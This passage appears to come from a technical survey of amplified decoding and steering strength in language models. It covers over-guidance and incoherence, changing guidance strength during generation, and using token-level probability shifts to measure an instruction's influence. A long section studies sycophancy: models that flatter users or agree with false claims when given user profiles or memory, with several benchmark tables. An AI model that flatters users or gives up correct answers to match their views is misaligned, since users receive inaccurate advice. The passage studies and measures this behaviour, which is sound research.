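A target for one feature can't rule out caricature in others. The Flesch–Kincaid formula looks only at the length of sentences and words:

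grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

"When you push a toy car, it moves" gets a grade of −0.67, and "Wowza! Go car! Car go!" gets −0.78. The grades are almost the same, though only the first answer explains anything. Telling compliance from caricature requires a target, because without one any movement in the requested direction looks like progress. The target has to cover an answer's content as well as its style.

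### Over-guidance and incoherence

Exaggeration can also spoil parts of an output that the context wasn't about. Xu and colleagues call this over-guidance. In one of their images, strong guidance put so much weight on the word "banana" that an elephant's tusk became a banana. Other images had extra limbs or a second set of handlebars. The model had applied the prompt too strongly in places where it conflicted with the rest of the picture.

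For text, He and colleagues report that strengths of 4 and above typically cause trouble. At α = 6, an answer about chip design began with run-together scraps of words such as "Mechaniast engineer yourselfoot". Other answers contained bits of foreign languages or a stray web page title. They describe these as numerical issues, but rare tokens with very large ratios would produce the same symptoms even if the arithmetic were sound, and the method has no plausibility constraint to exclude them. Garbled text also appeared at α = 3, where the answer to the white user contained the phrase "genuine curiosity white person interested Science".

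Diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps, show a similar rise and fall. Buzzard (2025), in *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*, trained a small one to rephrase questions. Overlap with human paraphrases was highest at α = 1.5 and then dropped, while the outputs became more alike. One question came from a user who had forgotten their Gmail password and whose recovery address no longer worked. At α = 0, all five paraphrases were different, but some contained broken words such as "gma". At α = 1.5, three of the five were "how do i reset gmail password?" Guidance improved this weak model's text but made it less varied.

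The usual benchmarks can miss incoherence. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) strengthened six personas, including a humorous one and an evil one, in two models with seven and eight billion parameters. They used activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal state instead of changing the token scores. As the personas grew stronger, GPT-4.1 mini's ratings of the answers' coherence fell sharply. But scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, changed by less than half a per cent for all but one persona, even at strengths where the text was incoherent. Perplexity didn't reliably predict the loss of coherence, and scores for following exact instructions fell only after coherence had.

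The coherence rating covers made-up content as well as readability, and the results may not carry over exactly to decoding. Still, they suggest that a small loss on a multiple-choice test, like the 4.6% on OpenBookQA, is weak evidence about the quality of free text.

Strengthening the persona at only three of the model's attention heads harmed coherence much less than the usual method did. Izawa and colleagues suspect that the usual method also amplifies information unrelated to the persona. The shift in decoding has the same weakness when it includes side effects of the prompt.

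### Changing the strength along the way

If the opening of an answer sets its tone, one remedy is to amplify only the opening. The 2015 work on dull chatbots limited its subtraction to the first few words. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes Prefix Steering, a version for activation steering that applies a constant strength to a fixed number of tokens, then stops. In decoding, stopping early would also save most of the compute used by the second run.

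Other methods adjust the strength as they go, and *One Token Can Be Enough* describes two that do so in opposite directions. Dynamic Activation Composition compares the predictions with and without steering at each step and sets the strength to the KL divergence between them, up to a maximum, so it steers hardest where steering changes the predictions most. Adaptive Activation Steering uses a probe, a small classifier of the model's internal state, and steers harder when the probe's score is low.

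For a persona, the probe's rule looks safer. A large divergence may mean that the context is already having a strong effect, and amplifying it further is what replaces "When" with "Wowza". A probe trained to recognise the persona could reduce the strength once the persona was clear enough. Somebody would still have to set a target for how clear the persona should be.

A method can also be selective about what it strengthens. *SteerX* (2025), which personalises text, first identifies the tokens that a user's history influences. In a writing task, a variant labelled COS did best at strengths of about 0.2 to 0.3. Higher values exaggerated the user's preferences and made the content less accurate. These strengths apply to the model's internal state, so they aren't comparable with α.

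In diffusion language models, the strength can change from one refinement step to the next, but researchers disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Buzzard lowered it steadily. Late in the process, the runs with and without the input often agree on a token, so the small difference that remains is mostly error, which guidance amplifies. Lowering the strength allowed a higher starting value and gave a better peak score.

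Rojas, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion*, recommend the reverse, increasing the guidance strength during generation. Their models start with every token masked and fill the tokens in gradually. For a simplified two-token model, they proved that the result is a mixture of distributions that depend on the strength at different stages, and that it most resembles the distribution for the strength used late. Strong guidance at the start did harm, and in tests on images, rising schedules worked better than falling ones.

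They also traced some of the damage at high guidance strengths to a side effect of the sampling method, so not all of it is exaggeration. An ordinary decoder divides by the total Z to get probabilities, but in these models Z multiplies the speed at which they fill in tokens. Strong guidance therefore makes them commit to many tokens too early. Dividing by Z, a change of one line of code, improved the mathematics scores of the language model LLaDA 8B at every guidance strength tested.

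Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, let a small network learn the schedule for LLaDA 8B by trial and error. The tasks were writing a sentence with ten given keywords, shortening a sentence to 40–80% of its length, and turning a positive review into a negative one or the reverse. Each cell gives the success rate (%), followed by the perplexity under GPT-2, which is lower for more fluent text.

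| Schedule | Keywords | Length | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed strength | 71.4 / 61 | 76.0 / 302 | 99.0 / 185 | 32.8 / 137 |
| Rising steadily | 73.8 / 62 | 85.4 / 375 | 98.6 / 346 | 38.0 / 301 |
| Falling steadily | 66.2 / 89 | 65.6 / 397 | 98.4 / 165 | 27.0 / 99 |
| Learned | 74.6 / 56 | 92.8 / 206 | 99.4 / 145 | 40.2 / 110 |

Zhou and Van de Cruys conclude that rising schedules give more control but less fluency than falling ones. Rising schedules did produce much less fluent text for the reviews, but for keywords and length they beat falling ones on both control and fluency. In the learned schedules, the strength rose until about the middle of the process and then fell for keywords and length, but started high and declined for the reviews. The exact shape of a schedule matters as well as its direction. At making negative reviews positive,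 the learned falling schedule beat the best fixed strength, while a linear falling schedule did worse than the fixed strength.

The length task is the most informative about caricature, because a sentence can fail by being either too short or too long. The learned schedule raised success on this task by almost 17 points and preserved slightly more of the content. Training had rewarded the network for success and fluency, so some improvement on these measures was likely, but the test sentences were new.

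These schedules don't transfer directly to ordinary language models, which write from left to right. A late step in a diffusion model refines the whole text, while a late step in an ordinary model only adds to the end. If the amplification strength fell over time, an ordinary model would start in character and gradually drop the role, unless the opening it had written kept it in character.

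## Does amplifying what a model knows about its user cause sycophancy?

Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Many chat products give the model a description of the user, often a summary of earlier conversations, and a decoder can amplify that description's effect on the model's predictions to make answers more personal. He et al. did this with single statements such as "I am a toddler". *Drift* (2025) adds up several shifts in the predictions, one per attribute, weighted by the user's estimated preferences.

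If a description of the user already makes a model more likely to agree with them, amplifying the description's effect should make agreement even more likely. If the description changes only the model's vocabulary or choice of examples, amplification won't necessarily affect agreement.

### The argument in numbers

Suppose a user asks whether their business plan is sound, the right answer is no, and the model's answer depends on a single token, "yes" or "no". Let the push be shift(yes) − shift(no), the amount by which the description raises the log odds of "yes". Then

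log odds of "yes" = log odds without the description + (1 + α) × push

The table shows the probability of "yes", in per cent, for four invented descriptions.

| Effect of the description | Without it | With it (α = 0) | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Small push towards "yes" | 30 | 37 | 45 | 52 |
| Large push towards "yes" | 30 | 75 | 95 | 99 |
| Small push towards "no" | 30 | 25 | 21 | 17 |

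*THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy in almost the same way, as a change of answer caused by the user stating a belief. Agreement doesn't count if the model would have agreed anyway. On this definition, amplifying the effect of the user's stated belief directly amplifies sycophancy.

A push towards agreement can be reasonable, because a user's belief may be evidence. Someone who says that their own car has a diesel engine is probably right. *BASIL* (2025) therefore compares three versions of a question: one without a belief, one with a belief held by a third party, and one with the same belief held by the user. The change from the first version to the second is the effect of mentioning the belief, and the change from the second to the third is the effect of the belief being the user's own. Amplification against an empty reference multiplies both effects.

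### Do descriptions of users push models towards agreement?

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 38 students to use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks. Each student sent 90 messages on average. The researchers then gave five models these conversations, or a memory profile summarising them, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the responses, and its labels matched the majority label from human raters on 81.5% of a sample.

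The table shows the rate of sycophantic responses without any context and the change, in percentage points, with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | User's conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

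Conversations that contained nothing about the user also raised the rate, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama, so not all of the increase comes from knowing the user. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. A developer who amplified the whole context against an empty reference would strengthen all these effects.

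Jain and colleagues also asked the students how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Adding a student's conversations made no significant difference on average for either model tested. But the explanations moved closer to the student's views when the model could infer those views accurately, so a description that reveals someone's politics probably shifts explanations toward their views more than one that doesn't.

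Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested more directly whether the description has to fit the user. They wrote 3,298 messages for synthetic personas, each designed to elicit agreement with that persona. They measured inappropriate agreement, meaning agreement with claims that should be corrected or qualified. Across 14 models, a one-paragraph profile of the right persona raised it by 7.0 percentage points, while a profile of a different persona hardly changed it. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

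A profile by itself therefore doesn't make models agreeable on average. Mismatched profiles have a near-zero average effect, but they could still shift answers to individual questions in both directions, and amplification would enlarge those shifts too.

The effect of the matched profile also shrank as the conversation grew longer. After 32,000 tokens of questions and answers about mathematics, science and coding, the profile added 3.9 points. After a conversation of the same length with the matching persona, it added 1.8, perhaps because the conversation had already revealed much of what the profile contained. As with system prompts, amplification would probably have the most effect near the start of a conversation.

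Commercial and open-source memory systems have larger effects in *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of excessive personalisation. Its sycophancy questions include false factual claims and one-sided accounts of moral or social disputes, all written to fit a user's profile. The scores below run from 0 (complete sycophancy) to 100 (complete resistance). The ranges cover four ways of storing and retrieving memories.

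| Model | False facts, without → with memory | Disputes, without → with memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81 → 38–44 | 83 → 43–51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89 → 56–62 | 88 → 56–67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92 → 52–60 | 94 → 50–60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 → 41–57 | 92 → 55–61 |

Memory also led these models to include personal details in answers to questions unrelated to the user. Amplification would presumably make this worse too, even when there was no opinion to agree with. Hu and colleagues found that the models gave more than twice as much attention to each token of retrieved memory as to each token of the question, which may explain both problems.

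The push mostly follows the user's stated preference. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reversing the preference in a profile switched 94.8% of responses to the opposite side.

But a context can change a model's judgements even if it contains no relevant opinion. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), texts on other subjects made five models more likely to accept false claims about wind energy. Acceptance of false claims rose by 14 points more than acceptance of matching true ones. So a developer can't tell from reading a description whether it will affect only the model's vocabulary.

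These experiments support the first premise for most of the models tested, with large differences between models. Most of the questions were designed to invite agreement, so the results measure how susceptible the models are to sycophancy rather than how often it occurs in ordinary use.

### Giving the model an agreeable character

A related question is what happens when the amplified context describes the model's own character. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, gave 13 small open models 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. They measured how agreeable each persona was with a personality questionnaire and how often it agreed with opinions in 4,950 prompts. In nine models, more agreeable personas agreed with users more often, with correlations of up to 0.87. (The largest standardised difference between the more and less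 agreeable halves was 1.28 in the detailed results, although the abstract gives 2.33.)

In the same nine models, however, the average persona was less sycophantic than the model without a persona. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with 36% of the opinions by default and with an average of 5% when playing a persona. Over 99% of its personas, including nearly all the agreeable ones, were below the default rate.

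The effect of amplifying an agreeable persona would therefore depend on the reference. In Llama, the persona differs from the default assistant in the direction of disagreement, so amplifying that difference should make the persona less sycophantic. If the reference is a disagreeable persona, the difference is towards agreement. The prompts had no right answers and a program classified the responses by keywords, so these results are about agreement in general rather than errors.

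### Subtracting a leading question

If a user's hint causes sycophancy, subtracting the hint's effect should reduce it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models*, tried this with models that answer questions about images. They added misleading hints to ordinary questions, as in "Is there a dog in the image? It seems like there isn't." Their method first has a language model rewrite the question without the hint. It then runs the image model on both versions and combines the logits:

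score(v) = (1 + a) · z(v | neutral question) − a · z(v | leading question)

Here a is their own strength setting. If the hint is the context and the neutral question is the reference, this is the amplified score with α = −(1 + a). At a = 0, the model answers the neutral question. Larger values move its predictions past the neutral one, further away from the hint.

Three further parts adapt to each question:

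- The strength a grows with the JS divergence between the two predictions, so the method corrects more when the hint has changed more.
- The plausibility constraint is stricter when the model is more confident.
- A "sentiment scaler" is supposed to reduce the influence of emotional questions. As published, it multiplies every token's probability by the same number and then renormalises, so it has no effect.

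The table shows accuracy in per cent on two of the tests. POPE, used here in its hardest version, tests whether a model can tell if an object is in the picture. RealworldQA tests how well a model understands everyday scenes.

| Model | POPE: neutral / leading / corrected | RealworldQA: neutral / leading / corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 82.2 / 49.0 / 85.6 | 52.1 / 10.7 / 51.8 |
| CogVLM2 | 86.8 / 57.0 / 87.6 | 63.7 / 9.2 / 47.7 |
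| InternVL-1.5 | 78.8 / 59.0 / 78.6 | 59.1 / 40.8 / 50.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 84.6 / 70.9 / 84.8 | 56.9 / 42.2 / 54.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl2.1 | 80.0 / 51.5 / 79.9 | 55.7 / 32.2 / 42.8 |

The method undid nearly all the damage on POPE and much of it on RealworldQA. Zhao and colleagues write that accuracy on RealworldQA and a science test matched or exceeded the neutral level in all five models, but accuracy on RealworldQA was below that level in all five, by up to 16 points.

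Most of the recovery probably comes from removing the hint. On POPE, the corrected scores are close to those for the original neutral questions, which involve no contrast. With prompting alone, one model's F1 score fell from 84.3 to 77.4, so the contrast may help when the automatic rewrite is imperfect.

Another result suggests that something else contributed too. On MME, a broader test, the full method raised accuracy on already neutral questions from 63% to 80%. Zhao and colleagues say that the rewriting step leaves such questions essentially unchanged, so the two predictions should be almost identical and contrasting them should have almost no effect. The gain may have come from the plausibility constraint, since the ordinary answers were sampled and could include unlikely tokens.

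Telling a model to be careful worked less well in these tests. A more detailed prompt left Qwen-VL at 49.2% on POPE and lowered CogVLM2 from 57.0% to 36.1%. But instructions can help text models. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), an instruction against sycophancy raised a Qwen model's accuracy by up to 7.2 points when users stated false beliefs.

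### When the user is right

Zhao and colleagues also tried hints that pointed to the correct answer, and accuracy mostly held up, with some small drops. In these tests the image already contained the answer, so the model could often find it without the hint. In conversation, by contrast, users often know things the model cannot check.

In an invented example, a model gives a 45% chance that a blurred photograph shows a dog. The user, who took the photograph, says that it does, which raises the chance to 80%. With a = 1, the method would lower it to 14%, because it subtracts the effect of the hint whether or not the hint is true. Answering the neutral question would at least leave the chance at 45%.

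Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found a similar drawback with activation steering, which changes a model's internal state. Buchan presented Llama 3 8B with both sides of each topic, such as "cats are better than dogs" and the reverse, or "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round". Before steering, the model agreed more than 90% of the time with both sides of some matters of taste, and about as often with true statements about well-established facts. Steering against agreement, at the highest strength that still gave coherent text, reduced agreement to 9% on those matters of taste and 72% on the true statements. The method therefore mainly reduced sycophantic agreement, but it also made the model less likely to agree that the Earth is round, which a test that presented only false claims would have missed.

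Even if subtracting a quantity lowers sycophancy, adding it may not raise sycophancy. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reports that both subtracting and adding a sycophancy vector lowered sycophancy in two Llama 2 chat models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports a possible cause in another model, SmolLM3-3B. Steering pushed the model towards one answer letter, A or B, regardless of which answer agreed with the user. The model was already choosing the sycophantic answer almost every time, so a push towards either letter could only lower its sycophancy score. Amplified decoding should have less of this problem, because a letter preference that is the same in both runs cancels in the shift.

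### Obvious flattery and quiet agreement

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) distinguishes sycophantic praise, which is unwarranted flattery, from sycophantic agreement, where a model gives up a correct answer to match the user's view. An increase in sycophancy may involve only one of them.

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model answer 25 prompts, then rewrite each answer three times to be more sycophantic and three times to be less so. The original answer is level 0. Each prompt combined a user's job, political views and hobbies with a question to which that user would probably favour one answer. A second model rated each text from 0 to 4 on several traits.

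| Level | Flattery | Conformity to the user's belief | Politeness | Submissiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| −2 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.56 | 2.48 | 0.04 |
| +1 | 4.00 | 1.68 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| +2 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| +3 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.88 |

Flattery reached the top of the scale after one rewrite and stayed there. Conformity to the user's belief barely rose at first and then fell. The most extreme texts resembled caricatures, with long strings of titles such as "Supreme Leader" and "Trailblazer" that may have left little room for the question.

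A model wrote these texts on request, and none came from amplification. If amplification followed the same pattern, a moderate strength could be more harmful than a high one, because users might not notice that a calm, plausible answer had moved towards their opinion, while most would notice being called a supreme leader. A test that measured only conformity might then show an improvement at high strengths, even though the answers had become absurd.

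### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have measured sycophancy while raising α on information about the user. He and colleagues report the closest evidence, a single model output that made *Blade Runner 2049* sound like a comedy to a user who liked comedies.

Once we know the push, the formula gives the result for a choice between two tokens. The effect of amplification on complete answers is an open question. In a complete answer, the model can agree in the first sentence and add a correction in the third, and both runs continue the text that amplification has produced.

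A good test would use several open-weight models and an equal number of true and false claims. Each claim would appear with four contexts:

1. a profile of a user who would like the claim to be true,
2. a profile of a user with no connection to it,
3. the first profile, but attributed to someone other than the user,
4. no profile.

The models would write full answers at strengths from −1 to 3, with and without a plausibility constraint. In the main runs, the reference would have no profile. A second set of runs would use the unrelated profile as the reference, to cancel the effects of having any profile at all.

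Graders would need to know which claims were true, and would rate agreement, flattery and coherence separately. A multiple-choice version could check how much amplification shifts the model's choices, as long as every question appeared with its answers in both orders. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) did this because one of its models, Gemma 2 27B, had a 93% bias towards option A.

If the argument is right, agreement with false claims should rise with α under the first profile, and by more than under the second or third. If agreement rose as much under the third profile, the models would be treating the belief as evidence, whoever held it. If it rose equally under all the profiles, the cause would be a general tendency to answer yes. The increase should also be steepest in the models that the profile already affects most at α = 0, and close to zero in models it barely affects.

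## Can the shift measure how much an instruction influenced a response?

The shift can be measured on a finished response, even if no decoder amplified it. A developer could use it to check whether a new line in a system prompt does anything, and an auditor could use it to check whether a patient's gender affected a medical answer. But influence can mean several things, and the same response can show a lot of it by one measure and almost none by another.

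### A token, a response or a whole prediction

Suppose a model with the instruction "respond enthusiastically" begins its reply with "Wow, good question". The probabilities here are again invented.

| | Wow | , | good | question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| With the instruction | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Shift (nats) | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

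A single token's shift measures the instruction's influence at that point. Adding up the shifts gives a measure for the whole text, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

Σ_t shift(y_t) = log p(response | context) − log p(response | reference)

The four shifts add up to 1.6 nats, so the instruction made this reply about five times as likely (e^1.6), almost entirely because of the first token. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) computes the same difference for user prompts, for example by scoring "The capital is Tokyo" with and without a question about Japan's capital before it.

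Neither number accounts for words the model could have written but didn't. If the reply had begun with "Well", which had a probability of 0.25 in both runs, the first shift would have been 0, even though the instruction had made "Wow" five times as likely. A divergence between the two predictions includes every possible word, so the KL divergence at the first token is 0.23 nats whichever word the model picks. To get one figure for an instruction, researchers can average the divergence over the positions in a response or over many responses.

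The sum and the average of the shifts behave differently as a text gets longer. A shift of 0.05 at each of 100 tokens adds up to 5 nats, which makes the text almost 150 times as likely, although no single token stands out. If "Wow, good question" were followed by 96 tokens with shifts of zero, the sum would stay at 1.6, but the average would fall from 0.4 to 0.016.

### From one response to many

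The KL divergence at a token is the average shift of the words the model would choose there with the instruction in place. The same holds for complete responses:

KL(context ‖ reference) = average of Σ_t shift(y_t) over responses y written with the context

A single response is a noisy estimate of this average. Its sum can be negative even though the model wrote the response with the instruction in context. For example, a reply consisting only of "Certainly" would have a sum of −0.34.

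Replacing each token's shift with the KL divergence at that position gives the same average with less noise, because the divergence already averages over every possible next token. *Prompt Baking* (Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) uses this version to train a model to behave as if a prompt were present when it isn't. The method samples responses with the prompt, adds up the divergences at all positions and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total. Before the first adjustment, the total measures the prompt's effect.

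They also sample responses to many different questions. This matters a lot for measurement because an instruction about tone affects nearly every answer, while a rule about refunds affects only a few.

It also matters how the model wrote the responses. This is the average shift of the first token in the example:

| How the model wrote the replies | Average shift (nats) |
|---|---|
| With the instruction | 0.23 |
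| Without the instruction | −0.16 |
| With the instruction, amplified at α = 1 | 1.02 |

Only the first row is the KL divergence defined above. The second is the negative of the KL divergence in the other direction, so it is never positive. The third is high because amplification favors tokens with high shifts. Scoring amplified responses would therefore greatly overstate the instruction's effect in ordinary use.

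A simpler approach is to compare a response generated with the instruction to one generated without it. But greedy decoding can produce the same text both times even if the probabilities have changed, and sampling can produce different texts even if they haven't. Once the two texts differ, later predictions are based on different preceding words as well as different instructions. Scoring one fixed text avoids these problems, but it measures only the predictions along that text, so it can't show that the model would have written about something else without the instruction.

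### What the shift can bring to light

Sanchez and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France" and, at each step of the continuation, ranked its whole vocabulary by shift from an empty reference. When the model could name a new subject, words for dragons ranked highest and years such as 1914 and 1944 ranked lowest. After "France," the top five words were "crashing", "landing", "soaring", "swoop" and "plummet". They suggest using such rankings to compare a new prompt with the current one.

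A word can rank high even when the model is unlikely to write it. Only three words in the continuation, "landing", "Cathedral" and "circled", were among the top five at their step. When the model was about to name the Eiffel Tower, the top two words were "Griffith" and "Zeus".

Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2023), in *Surfacing Biases in Large Language Models using Contrastive Input Decoding*, wanted to see differences in complete phrases. Their method takes two inputs that differ slightly and multiplies each token's probability by

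exp( λ × [ p(v | first input) − p(v | second input) ] )

This method uses the difference between the probabilities, not between their logarithms. That difference can't exceed 1, so very rare tokens cause little trouble and λ can be as high as 50. But the method hardly registers changes in unlikely tokens, such as a rise in probability from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000.

In one test, a T5 model explained why an aspiring doctor, either a woman or a man, had failed a hospital interview. With greedy decoding, it said both were "too nervous". At λ = 50, it said the woman "wore the wrong outfit to her interview" and the man lacked the required skills and experience. In a similar test about job interviews at a technology company, raters judged 10% of T5's ordinary explanations for Egyptian men's names to be biased, and 45% at λ = 10. For American men's names, the figure was zero throughout. The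 method can reveal a tendency that doesn't show up with greedy decoding, but a phrase that appears only at λ = 50 may be very rare in normal use.

Yona and colleagues also used λ to measure the effect of an edit. They raised λ until the two continuations were less similar in meaning than a set threshold. The less contrast an edit needed, the stronger its effect. By this measure, T5 was quite sensitive to changes in syntax, which most users would expect to matter little.

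### Working backwards from a text

He and colleagues run their method in reverse. They take a finished text and look for the strength α at which an amplifying decoder would have been most likely to write it. Setting the derivative of the text's log-probability to zero shows what this means. At the best α,

Σ_t shift(x_t) = Σ_t (average shift of a token drawn at strength α)

So the inferred strength α is the one at which a typical text would have the same total shift as this one. An α near 0 means the text reflects the context about as much as a normally prompted response would, and an α near −1 means it looks like text written without the context.

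A single word is weak evidence, however. In the enthusiastic example, "Wow" is most probable at the highest strength considered and "Certainly" at the lowest. "Well" is most probable at about α = −0.45, but its probability there, 0.26, is almost the same as at α = 0, where it is 0.25.

He et al. used this to rank hateful tweets by how strongly they promote a stereotype, and their rankings agreed better with three human raters than GPT-3.5's scores did. They also held the strength fixed and compared contexts to find which of several implied claims, such as that immigrants are invaders or that they should be deported, made a tweet most likely. The table shows the accuracy in per cent.

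| Target of the tweets | Options | Context Steering | Asking a model directly | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 2 | 82 | 50 | 88 |
| Immigrants | 3 | 47 | 37 | 64 |
| Muslims | 2 | 60.5 | 62 | 63 |

With 50 to 70 tweets per group, the margins of error are nine to fourteen points. The advantage over asking directly is therefore clear only for the first group, where the direct answers were no better than guessing. People didn't do much better than guessing on the third group either, so its labels may be unreliable.

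The inference can also fail when a text is unlike anything the candidate contexts would produce. He and colleagues generated an explanation using the context "I am a toddler" and then inferred where it lay between explanations for a beginner and for someone familiar with science. The inference placed it further from the beginner end than the explanations generated for beginners, because its playful text resembled neither kind of explanation. They advise checking that the texts are similar before inferring a strength.

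A hidden prompt can be much easier to identify from several responses than from one. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) uses a log-likelihood ratio from an Olmo base model to infer which hidden prompt produced a set of responses. It measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a random case from one group scores higher than a random case from the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For telling a "secret harm" prompt from no prompt, the AUC was 0.61 with one response, 0.78 with ten and 0.93 with thirty.

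These figures already exclude the effect of answer length, since a sum can grow with length alone. For a prompt about loving owls, removing that effect lowered the AUC for a single answer from 0.88 to 0.81. In the other comparisons, it made almost no difference.

### Credit for single tokens in training

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good answers. For mathematics problems, a program often checks only the final answer, and every token in the solution gets the same reward, however much it contributed. Several methods from 2026 use the shift to decide which tokens should get more reward. After the model has written its solution, they add extra information to the context, such as the correct solution, and recompute each token's probability.

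*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) defines a token's reward as its log-probability with the reference solution minus its log-probability without it. This gives every token a signal even when the final answer is wrong. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) describes a method that uses feedback on the attempt instead of a reference solution, and *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) computes the difference for every token in the vocabulary, not just the one the model wrote. As *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) notes, a token gets no credit in any of these methods if the extra information leaves its probability unchanged.

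Li and colleagues weight the ordinary reward by the divergence instead. For their vision-language models, the best reference was the original question plus a request for a wrong answer. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two predictions would then reflect the probability the model assigns to the response being correct. Training with these weights gave better results on reasoning tests than giving every token the same reward.

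But such a score doesn't necessarily measure a token's contribution to success. In *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of the equation 2z + 3 = 11 and a hint that contains the steps and the answer. A model without the hint writes "Let's think step by step" and solves the equation correctly. A model with the hint would be less likely to start that way, and the shifts in their example add up to −2.6 even though the solution is correct.

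They then tested a score of this kind on gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, with problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. The score contrasted a helpful explanation with a plausible wrong one, both written by another model. It distinguished correct from incorrect solutions no better than chance (AUC 0.505). Training with only the final result as a reward gave 64.2% accuracy, while five ways of using token scores gave between 24.2% and 33.9%.

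A simpler score, which compared the helpful explanation with no explanation, was negative on average for both correct and incorrect solutions. This is expected because the model wrote the solutions without the explanation, and the average shift of such texts can't be positive.

The results were very different for Qwen3-8B on biology questions, where the extra information was the correct answer. The score had an AUC of 0.81 to 0.92, and training with it raised accuracy on new questions by about 27%. A shift can therefore be a good training signal in one setting and useless in another. The model, the subject and the extra information all differed between the two experiments, so we can't tell which of these caused the difference in results.

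The score, a log-ratio of two predictions, would correctly rank tokens by their chance of success if one prediction were the model's true distribution of next tokens in solutions that will succeed and the other were its true distribution in solutions that will fail. An explanation labelled "helpful" doesn't guarantee that the predictions meet this condition. It may also change the format or length of the solution, and the shift includes those effects.

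*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) also points out that scoring one token at a time leaves out how each token relates to later ones. A token that begins an unusual solution may score low because it fits the example solution poorly, even if the unusual solution also works.

### Large shifts that leave the answer unchanged

Bi and colleagues studied single tokens to learn why models often ignore a document even when told to follow it. They gave Llama 2 7B false statements that contradicted what it had memorized, and found the first token where the statement's answer and the memorized answer differed. They then recorded the logits of both tokens with and without the statement and the instruction to use it. The difference between two logits in the same run is the log odds between the tokens, so their figures show how far ahead the memorized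 answer was.

| False statement | Lead of the remembered answer, before → after (nats) | Change | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United Kingdom is in Asia | 7.4 → −0.7 | 8.1 | Asia |
| London is in Australia | 13.7 → 4.6 | 9.0 | Europe |
| France's official language is English | 7.1 → 0.5 | 6.5 | French |
| Spain's official language is Arabic | 2.0 → 1.3 | 0.7 | Spanish |

In the third row, the logit of "English" rose from 12.21 to 17.06, and the logit of "French" fell from 19.27 to 17.58. This multiplied the odds of "English" against "French" by almost 700, but greedy decoding still chose "French". Amplifying the same difference at a strength of just 0.08 would have changed the answer.

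The first two rows make it harder to infer compliance from the shift. The statement about London moved the log odds further than the one about the United Kingdom, but only the United Kingdom statement changed the answer. Whether the answer changes depends on how far ahead the remembered answer was before the context was added, as well as on how far the context moved the log odds.

The number of changed answers also depends on the decoding rule. If "English" and "French" had been the only options, sampling would have produced "English" 37% of the time. Counting changed answers would then suggest a substantial effect with sampling and none with greedy decoding, even though the predictions were the same. Bi and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common each outcome is.

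### Would a harmless rewording have done the same?

Changing a prompt always changes its wording as well as its meaning, and both affect a model's predictions. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) found that the template around a question accounted for more of the variation in next-token logits than the question itself in all but two small GPT-2 models.

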